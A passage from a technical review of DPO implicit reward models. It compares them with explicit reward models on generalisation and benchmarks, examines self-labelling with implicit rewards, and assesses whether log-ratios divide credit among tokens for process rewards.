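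| Test pairs | Chat-trained, implicit | Chat-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6% | 75.2% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9% | 68.7% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6% | 64.5% | 47.5% | 48.4% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2% | 66.2% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| RewardMATH | 59.3% | 59.4% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
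| Other mathematics | 73.7% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| Code | 83.0% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 60.4% |

After training on chat, the explicit reward ranked every version of the chat answers better, but the implicit reward was better on average on mathematics and code, with 72.0% accuracy against 62.1%. After training on mathematics, both were close to chance on chat, and the implicit reward was better on code. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit reward transfers well to new subjects.

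The chat results only partly support the token explanation. Paraphrasing lowered the implicit reward's accuracy by 6.7 points and the explicit reward's by 6.5, so the gap between them hardly changed. Translation narrowed the gap, even though it replaces nearly all the tokens. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test already tests new wording, because held-out answers resemble the training answers in substance but use different words. That could explain the gap on the original answers, but not why translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more.

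The mathematics results are stronger evidence. Both rewards scored about 97% on solutions like those in training, but on solutions from another source the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. An implicit reward trained on chat scored 73.7% on those same pairs. The one trained on mathematics had evidently learned something about how RewardMATH's solutions were written that did not apply to the other source.

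Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points between the explicit and implicit rewards on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues had found almost none. This may be because Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. Shi and colleagues also found that the explicit reward's advantage grew as the number of pairs fell.

The reference model does not seem to be the cause. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern was similar when Razin and colleagues scored answers by log-probability alone. It also persisted when they computed the explicit reward from the average of all the tokens' hidden vectors instead of the last token's.

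### Is judging easier than generating?

A rival explanation is that the implicit reward is harder to learn because judging an answer is simpler than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this idea on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models. It trained three rewards from the same SFT model and pairs: an explicit reward, a reward based on log-probability alone, and DPO's log-ratio. The explicit reward was the most accurate on held-out pairs, and the log-ratio was the least accurate. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of a growing number of new summaries.

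The explicit reward also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same labels. The policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the explicit reward picked the best and worst, and another round of DPO on those pairs raised the win rate. This round used no new human judgements, so the improvement had to come from something the explicit reward had learned that the policy had not.

Two findings support the idea that judging a summary is the simpler task. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size. And the extra round stopped helping on two tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing:

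- When the summaries were only two words long, the extra round raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- When the true reward was ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares in order with a human-written one, the extra round brought no improvement. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it can simply write it.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, also attributes DPO's weaker generalisation to the difficulty of generation. It reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well, and gives inefficient learning over a large vocabulary with many rare tokens as the reason. Its remedy, dropping the log-softmax (the step that turns logits into log-probabilities), made the reward more effective.

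That remedy fits the token explanation equally well. Without the log-softmax, raising the logit of "yes" no longer lowers the score of "certainly". If the hidden vectors are fixed, the coefficient ρ reduces to its first term, 1(a = b), which is never negative. But a sum of logits is not a log-ratio of probabilities, so DPO's derivation no longer links the score to the RLHF optimum.

Razin and colleagues reply with their Hamiltonian cycle experiment, in which the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly although the model generated no correct cycles. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to generate correct ones, and a gap between the two abilities does not by itself make the implicit reward less accurate. The experiment covered only one synthetic task with graphs of ten points, so it cannot rule out that generation sometimes interferes with judging.

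The two-word and ROUGE-L tests do not settle the dispute. ROUGE-L is based on shared words, which a token-sensitive scorer measures well, so the explicit reward should have no advantage under either explanation. The two-word test is more informative because very short answers are a hard case for the implicit reward under Razin and colleagues' theorem, yet the explicit reward hardly helped. But the theorem applies only to words missing from the training data, and short summaries probably reuse many of the same words. The test also measured the policy's win rate instead of ranking accuracy.

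The two explanations can both be right, because they explain different outcomes. The evidence more directly supports token sensitivity as a cause of ranking errors, but Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain why policies trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF.

### DPO models on public benchmarks

Implicit rewards look better on public benchmarks. *RewardBench*, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety, reasoning and older preference datasets, reports that DPO models did well on everything except the older datasets. Ten of these models became clearly less accurate when scored without their reference models. This is a practical problem because some developers do not document which reference model they used.

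The models in these rankings were trained on different data, so the rankings do not isolate the effect of using an implicit reward. Lin and colleagues ran the benchmark on matched Gemma 2B models.

| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 60.1% | 56.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8% | 69.4% |

The explicit reward scored higher than the implicit reward when trained on two of the three datasets. The exception was Arena, mainly because of reasoning, where the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit reward 62.0%.

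*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model scores answers lower for subtle errors, regardless of style. Across nearly 40 models, those trained with DPO did better than comparable explicit ones. The benchmark is hard for both kinds, and even an explicit reward model with 340 billion parameters reached only 69.5%. The RewardBench 2 figures given earlier for DPO and AuxDPO come from comparing the answers' probabilities, so they are not evidence about the implicit reward.

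Explicit rewards are sensitive to wording too. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made ten kinds of change to the prompts or answers in chat pairs from RM-Bench and measured how much confidence 26 reward models lost in the preferred answer. Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models, and translation did so for 22; most of these models were explicit.

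The DPO models varied widely. Tülu 2 DPO 13B had no significant loss under any of the ten changes, while SOLAR 10.7B Instruct had the largest losses of all when the answers became longer or more structured. The models also differ in size and training data, so this does not contradict the matched comparisons. Also, if a reward's confidence was low before the changes, it could not fall much.

### When a model labels its own answers

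A developer can also use the implicit reward to keep training the model that defines it. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) have a DPO-trained model write 16 answers to each prompt. They score each answer by its implicit reward minus a length penalty, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They then mix these pairs equally with pairs from the original dataset, run DPO again, and repeat. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

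| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69% | 18.20% |
| Two more rounds on the original pairs | 4.96% | 21.04% |
| Two rounds, with the model prompted to act as judge | 14.14% | 21.80% |
| Two rounds, with labels from the implicit reward | 20.71% | 27.55% |

Self-labelling raised the win rates by 8.02 and 9.35 points without any new outside feedback. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, and an explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time. However, this comparison favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from the self-labelled dataset, which kept only the answers that the implicit reward had scored highest and lowest. This leaves out the close calls on which it would be least reliable.

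Lin and colleagues had found much smaller gains from implicit labels. Their model was smaller, and they scored answers to new prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues reused prompts from the original data. Lin and colleagues also did not report using a length penalty or mixing in old pairs, both of which made a large difference for Zephyr. The next table shows Zephyr's win rate after one round, starting from 12.69%.

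| Pairs used | No charge for length | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled only | 13.32% | 18.88% |
| Half self-labelled, half original | 15.92% | 19.03% |

Without a length penalty, the answers that the implicit reward scored higher were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it scored lower. The raw reward therefore improved the model by less than 1 point.

The length bias shows how errors can compound over several rounds of DPO when the implicit reward labels the training pairs. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so the resulting reward measures only what that round changed. If the reward scores confident wording slightly too high, it labels confident answers as preferred, DPO makes them more likely, and the new log-ratio favours confident wording again. The label records only which answer scored higher, so even a tiny difference in reward counts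 as a full preference in the next round.

The original pairs limit this drift because their labels do not depend on the current reward. Chen and colleagues could correct the length bias because length is easy to measure, but most errors are harder to detect. The researchers also warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse, and saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

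Likelihood displacement could make self-labelling dangerous. If a model from the refusal experiment labelled its own answers, its implicit reward would mark the harmful ones as preferred, and the next round of training would make them even more likely.

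## Whether the reward can be divided among tokens

The implicit reward of an answer is a sum with one term for each token:

r̂(x, y) = Σᵢ β log(π(tᵢ|x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(tᵢ|x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

An ordinary explicit reward model gives one score per answer, so a developer who wants to know where a long solution went wrong usually has to pay for labels on its steps. If each term in this sum reliably measured the value of one token, DPO would provide that information at no extra cost.

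### The log-ratio as an advantage

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, support this reading by treating an answer as a series of decisions. Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far, t the next token, and s′ the text after adding t. Each token earns a reward r(s, t), which may be zero until the last one. V(s) is the highest future reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can expect from s onwards:

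V(s) = β log Σ_t π_ref(t|s) × exp((r(s, t) + V(s′))/β)

V is 0 once the answer has ended. The optimal policy has the same form as for whole answers, but chooses one token at a time:

π*(t|s) = π_ref(t|s) × exp((r(s, t) + V(s′) − V(s))/β)

Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(t|s)/π_ref(t|s)) = r(s, t) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which measures how much better the token is than an exponentially weighted average of the possible continuations. In the sum of these terms over an answer, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum equals the answer's total reward minus V(x). Here V(x) is the β log Z(x) of the answer-level derivation.

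Suppose a model must add 2 and 3. It first writes "add" or "multiply", then "5" or "6". Answers ending in "5" have a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β = 1. The reference model chooses each method half the time, then writes "5" 90% of the time after "add" and 10% of the time after "multiply".

| Answer | Total reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
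| add 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| add 6 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| multiply 5 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| multiply 6 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The token "add" has a positive score, although only the result earns a reward, because it makes the right result more likely. A token's score depends on the reference model as well as the text. If the reference model wrote "5" half the time after either method, "add" would score 0 and the "5" after it would score 0.38.

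### Why labels on whole answers do not fix the division

Now suppose people value the method itself, so that "add" earns 1, a 5 after it earns 0, and a 6 after it earns −1. Every answer has the same total as before, so people make the same choices between answers and the optimal policy is the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any two token rewards related by

r′(s, t) = r(s, t) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

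where Φ is any function of the text so far that is zero at the end of an answer. Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences between answers therefore cannot reveal which tokens earned the reward. The exact optimum still has a single set of log-ratios, which are the advantages.

With a limited dataset, the log-ratios themselves are also undetermined. Suppose the reference gives every token a probability of 0.5, and the only label prefers "add 5" to "multiply 6". These two policies have the same DPO loss:

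| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "add" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of 5, after either method | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Log-ratio of "add" | 0.47 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of the "5" after it | 0 | 0.47 |
| Log-ratio of "add 5" | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Log-ratio of "multiply 6" | −0.92 | −0.92 |

Policy 1 puts the reward on the method, while Policy 2 puts it on the result. A preference label comparing "add 6" with "multiply 5" would distinguish the two policies, but real datasets contain few such controlled comparisons. So in practice, how the reward is divided among tokens depends largely on how the network generalises.

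Rafailov and colleagues give an encouraging example from a Pythia 2.8B model trained with DPO on TL;DR. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. Both errors stood out in the model's token scores, while the scores of the other words hardly changed. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. Im and colleagues also found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the change in an answer's probability, so a very low score does not necessarily indicate an error.

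### Step rewards from right-or-wrong labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one normally requires a label for each step. Math-Shepherd estimates these labels automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 continuations.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by training a log-ratio on whole solutions. With l = 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, one version of their method minimises

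−l × log σ(r̂(x, y)) − (1 − l) × log(1 − σ(r̂(x, y)))

They then score each step by the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The sum from the start of the solution to the end of a step, which is the score of that prefix, satisfies

q(prefix) = β log E_ref(exp(r̂(x, y)/β))

where the average covers the reference model's continuations of the prefix. This holds because the average of π/π_ref over those continuations is the same ratio for the prefix alone.

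Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learns the expected outcome at each step. But the identity holds for any two language models, however badly trained, and it averages the model's own implicit reward. The average also gives extra weight to the continuations with the highest reward. If half of the continuations have a reward of 0.2 and half have −0.2, the ordinary average is 0, but at β = 0.05 the prefix scores 0.165.

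We also cannot read σ(r̂) as the probability that a solution is correct. The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so if the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average log-ratio over its correct solutions is at most log 2. At β = 0.05, this limits their average reward to 0.035, and σ(0.035) is only 51%. The scores can still be useful for ranking solutions.

To test the ranking, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. They then sampled solutions to MATH problems from three models, including the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ranked these solutions in sets of 4, 16 and 64, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

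| Method of choosing a solution | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 39.1% |
| Log-probability under the untrained Llama model | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 47.8% |
| Log-ratio, right-or-wrong loss | 48.4% |
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 50.4% |

The right-or-wrong version needed about a thirty-ninth of Math-Shepherd's computation. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results, though Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels are noisy. The untrained model already provided much of the gain over no selection, and choosing the best whole solution is only an indirect test of the step scores. The trained scorers were also poor at solving problems themselves. Llama's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after training with the DPO loss.

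### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these token scores in reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, starts with two copies of an SFT model, one as the policy and one as the reward model, and keeps the original as the reference. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong.
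2. The reward model gives every token a log-ratio, and trains on the marks with the right-or-wrong loss.
3. Each token's update combines the log-ratios from that token to the end of the solution with the solution's mark. Both are measured relative to the other solutions to the same problem.

Unlike in DPO, the policy and the reward model are separate networks.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PRIME and, for comparison, with the same kind of reinforcement learning using only the marks. After 240 steps, the average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without it, up from 28.8% before reinforcement learning. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531.

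Updating the reward model during training was essential. A reward model trained in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen started with high accuracy but became less accurate as the policy changed. Another started as a copy of the SFT model, so it initially gave every token a score of zero, but with updates during training it became more accurate and led to a better policy.

These results support PRIME as a training method but are weaker evidence that it credits the right tokens. The main comparison was with a run that had no token rewards. A stricter control would spread each solution's total reward evenly over its tokens to test whether PRIME's advantage disappeared.

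Token-level scores may also be too fine-grained for some tasks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that they added noise when models acted over several turns, and that scoring whole steps worked better.

### Training on prefixes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training with these methods constrains only the sum of the token rewards over a complete solution, but a process reward model has to score unfinished solutions. The credit for each token is therefore "weakly identified", as it is for the two policies in the arithmetic example.

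They keep the log-ratio but train it on every prefix. The score of the first k tokens is their average log-ratio:

v(k) = (β/k) × Σ_{i≤k} log(π(tᵢ|x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(tᵢ|x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

For every k, the loss pushes v(k) above a margin m if the solution is right and below −m if it is wrong. This does not assume that every step in a correct solution is correct. If 70% of the continuations from a prefix succeed, about 70% of the labels on that prefix will be positive. But long solutions rarely share more than their opening words, so the network must still generalise from similar prefixes.

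The researchers compared this prefix-value method with the right-or-wrong loss on whole solutions. One test was choosing the best of several solutions, and the other was ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates the error in a solution. ProcessBench results are F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Best solution, whole-solution loss | Best solution, prefix loss | Locating errors, whole-solution loss | Locating errors, prefix loss |
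|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1% | 28.1% | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7% | 46.8% | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% | 8.6% | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3% | 20.7% | 30.0 | 38.3 |

On three of the four models, the two losses were almost equally good at choosing solutions but differed clearly at locating errors. A reward can therefore rank whole solutions well and still divide the credit badly among tokens. However, part of the difference may arise because the ProcessBench solutions had a different format from the training solutions, and the implicit reward is known to rely on token-level cues that may not carry over to a new format.

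The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning. The last three columns add token rewards to the marks.

| Model | Marks only | PRIME | DPO rewards | Prefix-value rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 34.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

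PRIME beat marks alone by less than 1 point on the Qwen models and did slightly worse than marks alone on the Llama models. Token rewards from DPO improved results on two models and worsened them on the other two. Prefix-value rewards gave the best result on all four models, but on the Llama models they beat marks alone by at most half a point.

Even this method is uninformative about single tokens. Gao and colleagues stopped solutions at random points, tried the five likeliest next tokens, and let the policy finish each one once. Over 2,500 such trials, the change in score due to the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. The score of the whole prefix did better, with an AUC of 0.64. (AUC is the chance that a successful case scores higher than an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

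The correlation is low partly because of a limit of the test. If a typical token changes the chance of success by 2 percentage points, even a score that measured this change perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.04 with the result of a single attempt. Gao and colleagues accept that the one-token signal does not estimate the eventual outcome and use it only as a local hint alongside the marks.

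### Checking a token's score

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* that, by Bayes' rule, the log-ratio of two models' next-token probabilities ranks tokens by their chance of leading to success if the first model gives the probabilities among solutions that will succeed and the second gives them among solutions that will fail. DPO's policy and reference do not generally meet this condition.

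A related score compares the probabilities that one model gives a token with different hints in its prompt. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the average token score separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.505. Five ways of training with these scores gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training only on whether solutions were correct. On biology questions, with another model and the correct answer as the hint, the AUC was between 0.813 and 0.924, and training improved accuracy by 26.8% to 28.0%.

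Nguyen and colleagues recommend this check before training on token scores. It also suits DPO's log-ratios, because true advantages must add up to a higher total for a correct solution than for an incorrect one to the same problem. Failing the check is strong evidence against the token scores, but passing it does not validate the division, since Policies 1 and 2 would do equally well on their labelled pair.

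Checking agreement with labelled step errors is a more direct test. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents the most accurate process reward model trained only on final results, and reports that it still performs worse than models trained on human step labels.

A developer can also test the scores by replacing one part of a solution and comparing how often the two versions lead to a correct answer. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 200 continuations of each version, but a difference of 2 points takes about 5,000. This makes whole steps much easier to validate than single tokens.

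Until a developer has run such checks, a token's log-ratio is best used to suggest which steps a person or program should inspect, or to supplement a reliable grade for the final answer. In open-ended conversation, where no program can grade the final answer, people would have to label the faults within answers to validate the token scores, and dividing the reward was supposed to avoid that expense.
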